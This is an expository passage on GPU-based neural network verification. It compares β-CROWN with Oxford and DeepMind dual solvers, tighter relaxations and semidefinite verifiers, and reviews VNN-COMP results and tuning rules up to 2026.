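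The completeness proof considers the leaves of the branch-and-bound tree, where branching has split every unstable ReLU. At a leaf, no slopes remain to choose and the intermediate bounds no longer matter. The bound is a concave function of β, so supergradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to the best value. That value equals the optimum of the linear program, which is exact because the network is linear on the leaf. If no input satisfies the leaf's constraints, the bound rises without limit, and the verifier detects this when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. β-CROWN therefore needs no linear programming solver to be complete.

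The ascent runs for only 20 steps per subproblem, so it can fail to detect that a subproblem is infeasible. The verifier then wastes time splitting that subproblem further, but it never proves a false property. Wang and colleagues add that in most runs the verifier finishes or times out long before it has split every unstable ReLU, so in practice β helps by tightening the bounds higher up the tree.

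### The comparison with BaDNB

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the 300 properties of the OVAL benchmark, with the usual one-hour limit per property. They ran it with BaBSR's branching rule and with FSB, the rule from BaDNB. The table shows average times, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
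| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

Three timeouts account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average on Base, and timeouts also make up most of BaDNB's average. β-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds on the Base properties it solved, and BaDNB averaged about 62 on those it solved, but the two sets of properties differ.

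β-CROWN with FSB processed about 208,000 subproblems per property on Base, more than five times BaDNB's 38,000, and about ten times as many on Wide. This doesn't necessarily mean that its bounds were looser. A verifier that runs for a full hour on an unsolved property can add millions of subproblems to the total, and a faster one adds more. When the team ran β-CROWN on a single processor core, it timed out on 4% of the Base properties, almost as few as on the GPU, but processed only about 7,900 subproblems per property. On Deep, where neither verifier timed out, β-CROWN needed 41 subproblems and BaDNB 368.

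The times for the two verifiers came from different machines. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and took most of the competitors' times, including BaDNB's, from the competitors' own papers. BaDNB's code was not yet public when Wang and colleagues submitted their paper. On one processor core, β-CROWN took 249 seconds on Base, less than BaDNB had taken with a GPU, which suggests that hardware does not explain the whole difference. On the other two networks, the single-core run was slower than BaDNB, at 178 and 47 seconds.

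Comparing two versions of the same program gives better evidence for β itself. The team turned off the optimisation of β in their own code, to imitate *Fast and Complete*, and compared this version with the full method on the seven networks from the linear programming test above, with a limit of three minutes per image. The full method verified more images on six of the networks, by 2.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the same number on the seventh. In a separate test on OVAL, optimising β helped more than optimising α.

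### Documented debts

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the verifier around β-CROWN came from Oxford and DeepMind. They follow the branch-and-bound framework of Bunel and colleagues, take both branching rules from the same line of work, and use a benchmark derived from Lu and Kumar's properties. Replacing BaBSR's rule with FSB nearly halved β-CROWN's average time on Base, but even without FSB, β-CROWN's average time was lower than BaDNB's.

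The β-CROWN paper describes BaDNB as concurrent work, although it also adopts BaDNB's branching rule, FSB. Both can be true if the researchers developed their bounding method separately and added FSB when the Oxford paper on BaDNB appeared. BaDNB's code was not available, so they presumably wrote their own version of the rule.

Two other design choices have shared or unclear origins. Wang and colleagues trace the batching of subproblems to their own group's earlier work and to a 2021 Oxford paper on tighter relaxations. They also mention the Oxford paper when explaining why they compute intermediate bounds only once, but they say only that it contains a similar observation, not that they took the idea from it.

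The β-CROWN team followed Wong and Kolter in deriving the dual, and Zico Kolter was on the team. They also cite Salman and colleagues for the link between CROWN and the dual linear program, and two other team members, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, co-wrote that paper. Most of the earlier work they credit for the bounding method was therefore co-written by members of the team.

β-CROWN cites DeepMind's 2018 dual paper once, in a list of bound propagation methods. *Fast and Complete* cites DeepMind's other 2018 paper, on learned verifiers, but not the dual paper.

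*Fast and Complete* describes Lagrangian decomposition as concurrent work that solves a much more complicated optimisation problem. Wang and colleagues object that it is only as powerful as a linear program and "needs many iterations to converge". The linear-program limit applies equally to β-CROWN when the intermediate bounds are fixed, as their own theorem shows. The objection about iterations is fairer, since Oxford's solvers used 100 or more in branch and bound and β-CROWN used 20, but both methods give a valid bound whenever they stop. The clearest difference, which they mention in an appendix, is that decomposition cannot easily optimise the intermediate bounds at the same time.

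### Did the β term come from the earlier duals?

The CROWN group knew about the DeepMind dual. The 2018 CROWN paper mentioned a recent Lagrangian dual method, and the 2019 paper that Zhang and Hsieh co-wrote with Salman analysed that dual in detail. By 2020, the group had also run Oxford's decomposition solver in its experiments. Like those earlier solvers, β-CROWN improves a dual bound by supergradient ascent on a GPU, stops after a limited number of steps, and accounts for split constraints without a linear programming solver. The calculation above also shows that its bounds are values of Oxford's dual function.

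Several facts suggest that β was developed separately. The problem it solves arose in the group's own verifier, and *Fast and Complete* had already identified that problem and given a counterexample. Attaching a non-negative multiplier to an inequality is a textbook technique, and Wong and Kolter's dual showed where to put the multiplier in the backward pass. Oxford's dual doesn't need a corresponding term, so there was none to copy. Wang and colleagues also derived the bound twice, and their first derivation starts from CROWN's backward pass and uses only weak duality.

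The solvers may plausibly also be similar because they share a source. De Palma and colleagues follow Salman and colleagues in treating bound propagation as a dual evaluated at one point, and a natural next step is to move that point to improve the bound. The Oxford group did this by changing ρ directly, while the CROWN group changed the slopes and later added β.

The CROWN group's later guide to reproducing the paper's results does not suggest a debt to the earlier dual solvers either. In the guide, *β-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the method as analogous to CROWN and do not mention Lagrangian decomposition. The guide is mostly installation steps and commands, so the omission is weak evidence.

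The β term looks like a separate extension of CROWN by a group that knew the DeepMind and Oxford work well. That work may have encouraged the group to optimise its bounds on a GPU, but they don't acknowledge such an influence in the papers. Wong and Kolter's dual and the group's own earlier work are enough to explain the method.

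## Did tighter relaxations repay their cost?

For a given set of intermediate bounds, none of the dual solvers described so far can give a tighter bound than the triangle linear program. Oxford and DeepMind both tried tighter relaxations while they were making these solvers faster. A tighter relaxation takes longer to solve, so it saves time overall only if it removes enough splitting to compensate.

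*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough formula for the trade-off between tighter bounds and time per subproblem. Suppose a subproblem has a lower bound p < 0 and each split raises the bound by an average of i. The verifier then needs about −p/i levels of splitting, and a full tree of that depth contains 2^(−p/i + 1) − 1 subproblems. With p = −0.6 and i = 0.1, the tree has 127 subproblems. If a tighter method raises every bound by 0.2, four levels are enough and the tree shrinks to 31. The tighter method is then worth using if it takes less than about four times as long per subproblem.

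The saving grows exponentially as i gets smaller, so tight bounds help most where splitting achieves little. Oxford's verifier starts with a fast method and uses the formula to switch to a tighter one in subtrees that look hard.

### A relaxation with too many constraints

The triangle relaxation describes a ReLU using only the total that enters it. Ross Anderson and colleagues (2020) obtained a tighter relaxation by also using the separate inputs that make up the total. The two-layer example from the discussion of β-CROWN shows the difference. It asks for a proof that

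F(x) = 0.9 − ReLU(0.6 + a₁ − a₂)

is positive, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the first two ReLUs. With CROWN's intermediate bounds of −0.4 and 1.1 on the last ReLU's input, the triangle linear program gives −0.017 and fails.

Let h be the last ReLU's output, and let t be a switch that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. If the relaxation allows t to take any value in between, the top edge of the triangle is equivalent to two constraints:

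- h ≤ 1.1t
- h ≤ 0.6 + a₁ − a₂ + 0.4(1 − t)

Anderson's relaxation includes further constraints, such as h ≤ a₁ + 0.6t. This constraint is valid because h = 0.6 + a₁ − a₂ for an active unit and h = 0 for an inactive one, and neither a₁ nor a₂ is ever negative. Without it, the linear program's optimum is at a₁ = 0.25, a₂ = 0 and t = 5/6, with h = 0.917. The constraint limits h to 0.75 at that point and to 0.85 everywhere, so adding it raises the bound on F to 0.05 and the proof succeeds.

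Each extra constraint corresponds to a subset of the ReLU's inputs, here a₁ alone. A unit with n inputs can have 2ⁿ − 2 such constraints. In OVAL's Base network, each unit in the last hidden layer has 1,024 inputs, so the number of possible constraints per unit has 309 digits.

A solver doesn't need to list all the constraints. It can find the most violated one at a given point by checking each input once and including it in the subset if that increases the violation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which Anderson co-wrote, gives a version of the relaxation without the switch and proves that the gap between the triangle and the tighter relaxation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues solved the linear program, added the most violated constraints and solved it again, but general-purpose solvers made this slow on larger networks.

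### Oxford's active-set solver

De Palma and colleagues moved this procedure into the dual so that it could run on a GPU. They could not simply add the new constraints to DeepMind's 2018 dual or to Lagrangian decomposition, because in the versions they considered, the inner minimisation would then require solving a linear program at every step instead of comparing a few values.

They instead moved every constraint into the objective except the fixed limits on each variable. As with the hidden outputs in the 2018 dual, the inner minimisation then sets each hidden variable to one of its limits. A multiplier of zero has the same effect as leaving the constraint out, so the bound is valid whichever constraints the solver leaves out. Their solver, Active Set, works as follows:

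1. Run supergradient ascent using only the constraints equivalent to the triangle.
2. At the current minimisers, find the most violated extra constraint for each unit.
3. Give these constraints multipliers, starting at zero, and continue the ascent.
4. After a fixed number of iterations, look for more constraints.

In tests outside branch and bound, Active Set added two constraints per unit at a time, up to seven. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, 600 iterations of Active Set gave better average bounds than Gurobi with one extra constraint per unit, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set also beat Gurobi when both ran on CPU cores, so its advantage was not due only to the GPU.

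The extra constraints make convolutional layers harder to implement. Each constraint uses only some of a unit's weights, and the selection can differ at every position in the image. The standard convolution code in deep-learning libraries applies the same weights at every position, so the team had to write its own.

Memory use also grows with each added constraint. The journal version of the paper introduced a second solver, Saddle Point, to avoid this. It stores only certain sums of the multipliers and uses a Frank–Wolfe method that adds at most one constraint per unit to those sums at each step. This requires capping the multipliers, which can exclude the best ones.

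The team then tested the solvers on the OVAL benchmark using BaBSR's branching rule. The table shows average times, with the average number of subproblems in brackets.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition dual, proximal solver | 884 s (82,700) | 568 s (43,800) | 281 s (10,800) |
| New dual, triangle only | 827 s (68,600) | 534 s (35,900) | 253 s (9,300) |
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 s (9,500) | 170 s (1,900) | 227 s (2,300) |
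| Active Set, 600 iterations, with switching | 360 s (4,800) | 181 s (1,400) | 148 s (1,100) |
| Active Set, 1,650 iterations, with switching | 463 s (7,500) | 286 s (1,600) | 251 s (1,100) |
| Gurobi, triangle first, then one extra constraint per unit | 949 s (1,600) | 762 s (500) | 800 s (400) |

On Base, 100 iterations of Active Set took about 3.7 times as long per subproblem as the triangle version of the same dual, but needed only about a seventh as many subproblems, so the average time halved. Timeouts fell from 19% to 7%. The gain was larger on Wide and small on Deep. Raising the iterations to 600 helped on two of the three networks, but 1,650 was slower than 600 on all three. Saddle Point came close to Active Set on Base but was much slower on the other two networks.

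The benchmark is biased towards properties that BaBSR found difficult. BaBSR used the triangle linear program, so this bias may favour tighter relaxations. De Palma and colleagues give this as a reason why the benchmark suits their method.

The first two rows also show that Lagrangian decomposition was not the only good way to solve the triangle relaxation on a GPU. Without extra constraints, the new dual did slightly better than Oxford's proximal solver on all three networks. It gave better average bounds in the separate tests too, which surprised the team.

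### Against faster verifiers based on the triangle

Active Set clearly beat Oxford's older triangle solvers but was slower than β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues quote times of 382, 166 and 190 seconds for Active Set on Base, Wide and Deep. With the same branching rule, β-CROWN needed about 60% of that time on Base, 70% on Wide and 3% on Deep. On Base, β-CROWN processed about 510,000 subproblems per property, compared with 12,000 for Active Set, and timed out about as often. It processed subproblems at about 70 times the rate, and its newer GPU probably doesn't account for all of that difference.

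BaDNB, Oxford's own verifier based on the triangle relaxation, matched Active Set on Wide and was faster on the other two networks. It used FSB and better intermediate bounds, but no tighter relaxation. These results don't show how Active Set would have performed with the same improvements.

Wang and colleagues concluded that in most settings the extra computation and the difficulty of implementing Oxford's approach efficiently cancelled out its benefits. This fairly describes the comparison with β-CROWN, but Active Set was worth its extra computation against a triangle solver on the same machine with the same branching rule.

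β-CROWN verified more images in less time than OptC2V, the linear programming method from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, on all seven networks for which OptC2V had results. On a small convolutional MNIST network, β-CROWN verified 72.7% of images in an average of 7 seconds, compared with 43.6% in 55 seconds for OptC2V. On the four fully connected networks, part of the gain came from a mixed-integer solver that β-CROWN used to tighten its intermediate bounds before branching.

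### DeepMind's semidefinite verifier

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley, including Bunel and Kohli, tried a relaxation further from linear programming. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) presents their method, SDP-FO ("semidefinite programming, first-order"), for verifying networks trained without regard to verification.

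The method starts by writing each ReLU, with input z and output a, as three constraints:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a(a − z) ≤ 0

The first two constraints make both a and a − z non-negative, so the third can hold only if one of them is zero. The three constraints are therefore equivalent to a = ReLU(z). The limits l ≤ a ≤ u become another quadratic constraint, (a − l)(a − u) ≤ 0.

SDP-FO moves all these constraints into the objective with multipliers. The objective then contains squares and products of variables, including products of units in neighbouring layers, which the triangle relaxation cannot represent. If we rescale all N variables to lie between −1 and 1 and turn the problem into a minimisation, the dual function is

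q = min [ c + g·x + ½xᵀHx ],

where the number c, the vector g and the matrix H depend on the multipliers. The products prevent the solver from minimising each variable separately, so it uses an eigenvalue to bound the whole expression. Let v be the vector (1, x), and let M be the matrix with 0 in its top-left corner, g along the rest of the first row and column, and H in the remaining block. Then g·x + ½xᵀHx equals ½vᵀMv. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of M, vᵀMv is at least λ times the squared length of v. No entry of v is larger than 1 in size, so its squared length is at most N + 1, and

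q ≥ c + ½(N + 1)·min(λ, 0).

The same argument works for the single product x₁x₂. The matrix for 2x₁x₂ has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is −1. The squared length of (x₁, x₂) is at most 2, so 2x₁x₂ ≥ −2. This gives x₁x₂ ≥ −1, which is the exact minimum.

The full method gives each variable an extra multiplier that shifts the diagonal of M, which makes the optimisation smoother. With the best multipliers, the bound equals that of an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues.

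### How SDP-FO saves memory

The interior-point solvers previously used for this relaxation need memory proportional to the fourth power of the number of units, which would be about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. SDP-FO finds the smallest eigenvalue of M with the Lanczos algorithm, which only needs to multiply M by vectors. Automatic differentiation can compute each product with a few forward and backward passes through the network, so SDP-FO never stores M and its memory use grows linearly with the number of units.

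Lanczos only approximates the smallest eigenvalue. An estimate above the true value would make the lower bound too high and could invalidate it, whereas the linear duals above give a valid bound even if the ascent stops early. SDP-FO therefore uses Lanczos during the ascent and an exact eigenvalue calculation for the final certificate. On a large convolutional network, the exact calculation took about five minutes, while Lanczos took a fraction of a second.

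On an MNIST classifier called CNN-A-Adv, with perturbations of 0.1, SDP-FO verified 87.8% of test images. A linear program verified 0.4%, and an attack showed that no method could verify more than 95.2%. On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-A-Mix, with perturbations of 2 brightness levels out of 255, SDP-FO verified 39.6% and the linear program 5.8%. The linear program seems to have been a weak baseline, because CROWN alone later verified 23.5% of a different sample of images on CNN-A-Mix, and the triangle linear program cannot do worse than CROWN when both use the same intermediate bounds.

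SDP-FO took up to three hours on one GPU for each problem on a convolutional network, although it verified most of them sooner. Its bounds also became looser as networks grew. On CNN-B-Adv, with about 20,000 activations, it verified 32.8% of images, while the attack results showed that at most 64.0% could be verified. Dathathri and colleagues say that larger networks would require further improvements to the relaxation or the solver.

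SDP-FO can also verify quadratic properties directly. The team tested this on a network that generates images from a short code, checking that the squared difference between the generated image and the original stayed within a limit when the code changed slightly. SDP-FO could verify changes to the code about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

### SDP-FO and β-CROWN on the same networks

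Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO and PRIMA on seven of DeepMind's networks. PRIMA, a verifier from ETH Zurich, tightens the triangle relaxation by adding linear constraints on small groups of ReLUs. The table shows the percentage of images verified and β-CROWN's average time per image. The upper limit on the percentage verified is the share of images that withstood an attack.

| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
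|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 (21 s) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 (32 s) | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 | 54.0 (12 s) | 63.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 (6 s) | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 (6 s) | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 41.5 (50 s) | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 | 50.5 (6 s) | 57.5 |

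The MNIST row uses perturbations of 0.3, three times as large as in the MNIST result above. Wang and colleagues say SDP-FO takes more than 20 hours per image because it must solve a separate problem for every wrong label.

They estimated that running SDP-FO on 200 images would take 5,400 GPU hours, so they copied its results for this table from DeepMind's paper and ran the other methods on the first 200 test images. DeepMind had used 500 images for four of the CIFAR-10 networks. Its paper gives the number as 100 for the other three networks, but two of the percentages reported for them, 43.4% and 39.6%, can't come from 100 images because they aren't whole numbers.

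These differences matter most on CNN-A-Mix, where SDP-FO's figure is far above CROWN's, slightly above PRIMA's and only 1.9 percentage points below β-CROWN's. With 200 images, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the order of SDP-FO, PRIMA and β-CROWN is uncertain. The 27-point difference on MNIST is much too large for sampling error to explain.

For two of the networks, Wang and colleagues also compared both methods' bounds on the same 100 random images, using only the most likely wrong label. β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with a loose relaxation, produced a tighter bound on every image after 3 minutes than the single semidefinite relaxation did after an average of 178 minutes.

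### Extra constraints in the backward pass

β-CROWN gave later researchers a faster way to use tight constraints. Its backward pass already includes a multiplier for each split, and other linear constraints can have multipliers too.

The original example, f(x) = 0.6 + a₁ − a₂, shows how much one constraint can help. Each of its ReLUs has a single input, so Anderson's relaxation is no tighter than the triangle. But the two outputs always satisfy a₂ − a₁ ≤ 0.5. If we give this constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0, we get the lower bound

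0.6 + a₁ − a₂ + γ(a₂ − a₁ − 0.5).

At γ = 1, the two outputs cancel and the bound is 0.1, the exact minimum. The triangle relaxation gave −0.15 and needed a split to prove the property.

MN-BaB, which Ferrari, Müller and colleagues at ETH Zurich introduced in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), uses constraints of this kind on groups of ReLUs. It takes them from PRIMA and optimises their multipliers on a GPU together with the slopes and split multipliers. The team reported certification gains of up to 28% on networks with higher accuracy than earlier verifiers had usually handled. MN-BaB follows the same general plan as Active Set, but its constraints and its bounding method, which extends β-CROWN's, do not depend on the Oxford solver.

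The CROWN group generalised the idea in GCP-CROWN (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, 2022). A cutting plane is a linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any behaviour of the real network. GCP-CROWN accepts cutting planes that combine the inputs, outputs and switches of any ReLUs. A mixed-integer solver generates them on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. The group reported that GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in the 2020 OVAL benchmark. Its bounding method again extends β-CROWN. The test cases included Oxford's benchmark and DeepMind's SDP-FO networks, and this reuse is clearer than any borrowing from their solvers.

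Cuts for large networks are hard to generate with general-purpose solvers. BICCOS, which Zhou, Brix and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2024), derives them from the branch-and-bound search. When the verifier proves a subproblem, it shows that no counterexample has that subproblem's combination of active and inactive ReLUs. In the example, no input makes the first ReLU active and the second inactive, so the switches must satisfy t₁ ≤ t₂.

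Such a cut adds nothing elsewhere in the same tree, because every other branch differs in at least one split. BICCOS therefore tries to remove splits that contributed little and checks that the proof still works without them. The shorter cut then applies to other branches. BICCOS also searches several trees with different splits, so that cuts from one can help in another. The researchers reported consistent gains over earlier verifiers, including on networks too large for previous cutting-plane methods. BICCOS builds on GCP-CROWN and is part of α,β-CROWN, so its connection to the Oxford work is mainly through branch and bound.

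SDP-CROWN (2025) uses semidefinite programming to derive linear bounds for propagation when perturbations are limited by their Euclidean length. These perturbations form a ball, but ordinary propagation gives each hidden unit its own interval, and together the intervals form a box that can be much larger. For example, the sum of n numbers can be as low as −rn in a box of half-width r, but only −r√n in a ball of radius r. SDP-CROWN's bounds take the ball into account and add one parameter per layer. Chiu, Chen and colleagues proved that these bounds can be up to √n times tighter than bounds that treat each unit separately, and tested them on networks with up to 65,000 units.

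SDP-CROWN cites SDP-FO as an earlier semidefinite verifier but doesn't reuse its eigenvalue calculation. It also addresses a different kind of perturbation from the per-pixel limits in the β-CROWN comparison, so its results don't show that semidefinite bounds would now do better in that comparison.

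## How did these verifiers fare in competition?

Most of the comparisons so far came from the methods' own developers, who often ran rival tools on different hardware or copied their published times. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, is a more independent test because its organisers have run every entry themselves since 2021, on machines of similar price. α,β-CROWN won in 2021, and its later wins include those in 2022 and 2026. Oxford's OVAL verifier never won overall. It took part in 2020, when there was no ranking, shared third place in 2021, and was absent in 2022 and 2026.

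### How the competition works

Each test, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally add up to no more than six hours. Entrants propose many of the benchmarks, and companies and other research groups propose the rest. Since 2024, entrants have also voted on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, the "regular track". Benchmarks that get votes from fewer than half of the entrants go into a separately scored "extended track".

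Teams submit scripts that install and run their tools on Amazon's cloud. They can choose a machine with many processors or one with a GPU, each costing about three dollars an hour. In 2021, the choice was between 48 virtual processors without a GPU and eight with one.

A proof or a valid counterexample normally earns 10 points, and a timeout or an answer of "unknown" earns nothing. The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points in 2021 and 2022, and 150 in 2026. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up the rescaled scores. In 2021, for example, α,β-CROWN earned 623 points on a benchmark of residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, and a tool called VeriNet earned 548, so their rescaled scores were 100 and 88.

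The penalty for wrong answers can cancel out the points earned for correct ones. On another 2021 benchmark, Marabou, a verifier built around Reluplex, solved 34 instances but gave 26 answers that the organisers judged wrong. Its total of −2,260 points counted as zero.

Two other rules affected the 2021 results. The fastest tool on each instance received two extra points and the second fastest received one. A counterexample that a simple attack could find was worth one point instead of 10. The organisers had dropped both rules by 2026.

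### A trial run in 2020

The organisers described the first VNN-COMP on its website as a friendly competition with no rankings. Eight teams ran their own tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) say in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that these differences made the results incomparable.

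OVAL was one of the eight. The slides for Bak's talk that year, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020), list a planned entry called "Branch-and-Bound (Oxford / DeepMind)", which was probably the same project. By 2021 DeepMind was no longer listed, and the team consisted of Alessandro De Palma, Florian Jaeckle and M. Pawan Kumar, all at Oxford.

### OVAL's shared third place in 2021

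Twelve teams entered the second edition, which had eight scored benchmarks. The organisers subtract each tool's start-up time from its running time, because loading libraries and acquiring a GPU can take several seconds. They measured start-up time in two ways, so *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports two sets of scores. The first uses one start-up time per tool, and the second uses separate times for CPU and GPU runs.

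| Tool | Score, one start-up time | Score, separate times | Instances solved | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 779.2 | 779.7 | 766 | Bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU |
| VeriNet | 701.2 | 705.0 | 717 | Interval propagation, linear programming and branch and bound on processors |
| ERAN | 581.1 | 643.4 | 656 | Constraints on groups of ReLUs, partly on a GPU |
| OVAL | 582.0 | 581.8 | 636 | Dual bounds and branch and bound on a GPU |

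ERAN was the only one of the four to use both modes, so the choice mattered most for its score. Third place also depended on how the organisers settled disagreements between tools. Tools did not yet have to supply counterexamples, so the organisers could either go with the majority or penalise a tool only if it disagreed with all the others. They awarded third place to both OVAL and ERAN.

OVAL's entry chose its splits with FSB, the branching rule from BaDNB. It computed bounds with β-CROWN and, on harder properties, switched to Active Set, Oxford's solver for a tighter relaxation. About three months after the β-CROWN paper appeared, the Oxford team was using its rivals' bounding method in place of the decomposition dual, which it had built BaDNB around. OVAL's placing is therefore evidence for FSB, and perhaps for Active Set, but not much evidence about the decomposition dual.

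Of the 198 points separating OVAL from α,β-CROWN, 163 came from two benchmarks that included networks OVAL did not support. OVAL could not handle residual connections, so it scored nothing on the residual networks, a benchmark proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. It scored 36.9 on a benchmark from the ERAN team because half of the instances used a sigmoid network, and OVAL handled only ReLU and pooling layers. Without the residual networks, OVAL's 581.8 points put it ahead of ERAN (562.8) but behind VeriNet (617.0) and α,β-CROWN (679.7).

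OVAL came first on two benchmarks, both with convolutional ReLU networks. One was its own entry, oval21, which used the three networks of the earlier OVAL benchmark with 10 images per network. Each instance had a 12-minute limit and required a proof against all nine wrong labels instead of one. The Oxford team used an attack and the optimised bounds from *Fast and Complete* to choose perturbation sizes that were neither trivial nor hopeless. OVAL and α,β-CROWN each solved 14 of the 30 instances, but OVAL was the fastest on 11 and α,β-CROWN on two.

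The other was cifar2020, an unscored benchmark based partly on networks from the previous year. α,β-CROWN solved 190 instances there and OVAL solved 187, but OVAL again earned more points for speed. Without the speed bonus, the two tools would have tied on oval21, and α,β-CROWN would have led on cifar2020. So OVAL was about as strong as the winner, and often faster, when the two tools had similar bounds and both supported the networks.

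### Later editions

Eleven teams entered in 2022, and the number of scored benchmarks rose to 12. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by ETH Zurich's MN-BaB and then VeriNet. All three used branch and bound on GPU machines. The top two also used constraints that link several ReLUs.

By 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for 13 tools. These were the top four:

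| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Properties proved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600, and Vibecheck was again second with 574.

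Developers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines a GPU branch-and-bound solver, slopes optimised in the style of α-CROWN, and several older techniques. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, encloses the network's possible values in zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope. On larger ReLU networks, it adds ReLU splitting and fast GPU computation. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of active and inactive ReLUs leads to a conflict, it records that combination so that it can avoid it elsewhere.

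GPU use spread among the competing tools. According to Brix and colleagues, every team in 2020 used only CPUs. Three of the 12 tools ran on a GPU machine in 2021, and 10 of 13 did in 2026, although one of those 10, NNV, did most of its work on CPUs. Ladner and colleagues say that the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

Bright, a newcomer, shows how well that combination can work without years of development. Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva at the University of Kent built it from published GPU propagation methods, including β-CROWN. Bright is still under development and supports only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, so it entered just 11 benchmarks and came seventh. But it averaged 91 points on those benchmarks, for a total of 1,000.5, while α,β-CROWN averaged 98 over all 24.

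### What can a win tell us about a technique?

A competition ranks whole tools, and the leading ones combine many techniques. In 2021, α,β-CROWN used Gurobi's mixed-integer solver to tighten intermediate bounds before branching on four of the eight scored benchmarks. By 2026, it also had the cutting planes of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and a branching method for activations other than ReLU. Its first places therefore don't show how much the β term contributed, and the controlled tests in the β-CROWN paper are better evidence of its effect.

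In the 2026 edition, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which provides a useful reference point. It runs an ordinary attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. An ordinary attack apparently settles most of the false properties, while most of the true ones need more than α-CROWN's optimised slopes. Branch and bound probably explains much of the difference in proved properties, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and had 14 wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

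Software quality can matter more than the method. Agate scored zero in 2026 after 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes part of this result to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples, which he has since fixed. Vibecheck came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score after two months, which suggests that a high placing may not require a long engineering effort. However, its developers could draw on years of published work, and one of them, Stanley Bak, had been entering another verifier since 2020.

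#### Tuning

Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, and in 2022 they could in practice choose them for each network. A high score may therefore depend on expert tuning that an ordinary user couldn't reproduce. Brix and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say tuning lets teams show the best their tools can do. They suggest restricting tuning on some benchmarks, which would encourage developers to build tools that set themselves up automatically.

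*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) reports that entrants had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test instances. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) report the same rule for the next two editions. This stops teams from tuning to the exact test instances, but they can still tune to the type of problem. The NeuralSAT team says its tool runs on all the benchmarks without any tuning, which makes its fourth place in 2026 more impressive. The 2026 organisers still list less tuning as an aim for future editions.

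#### Choice of benchmarks

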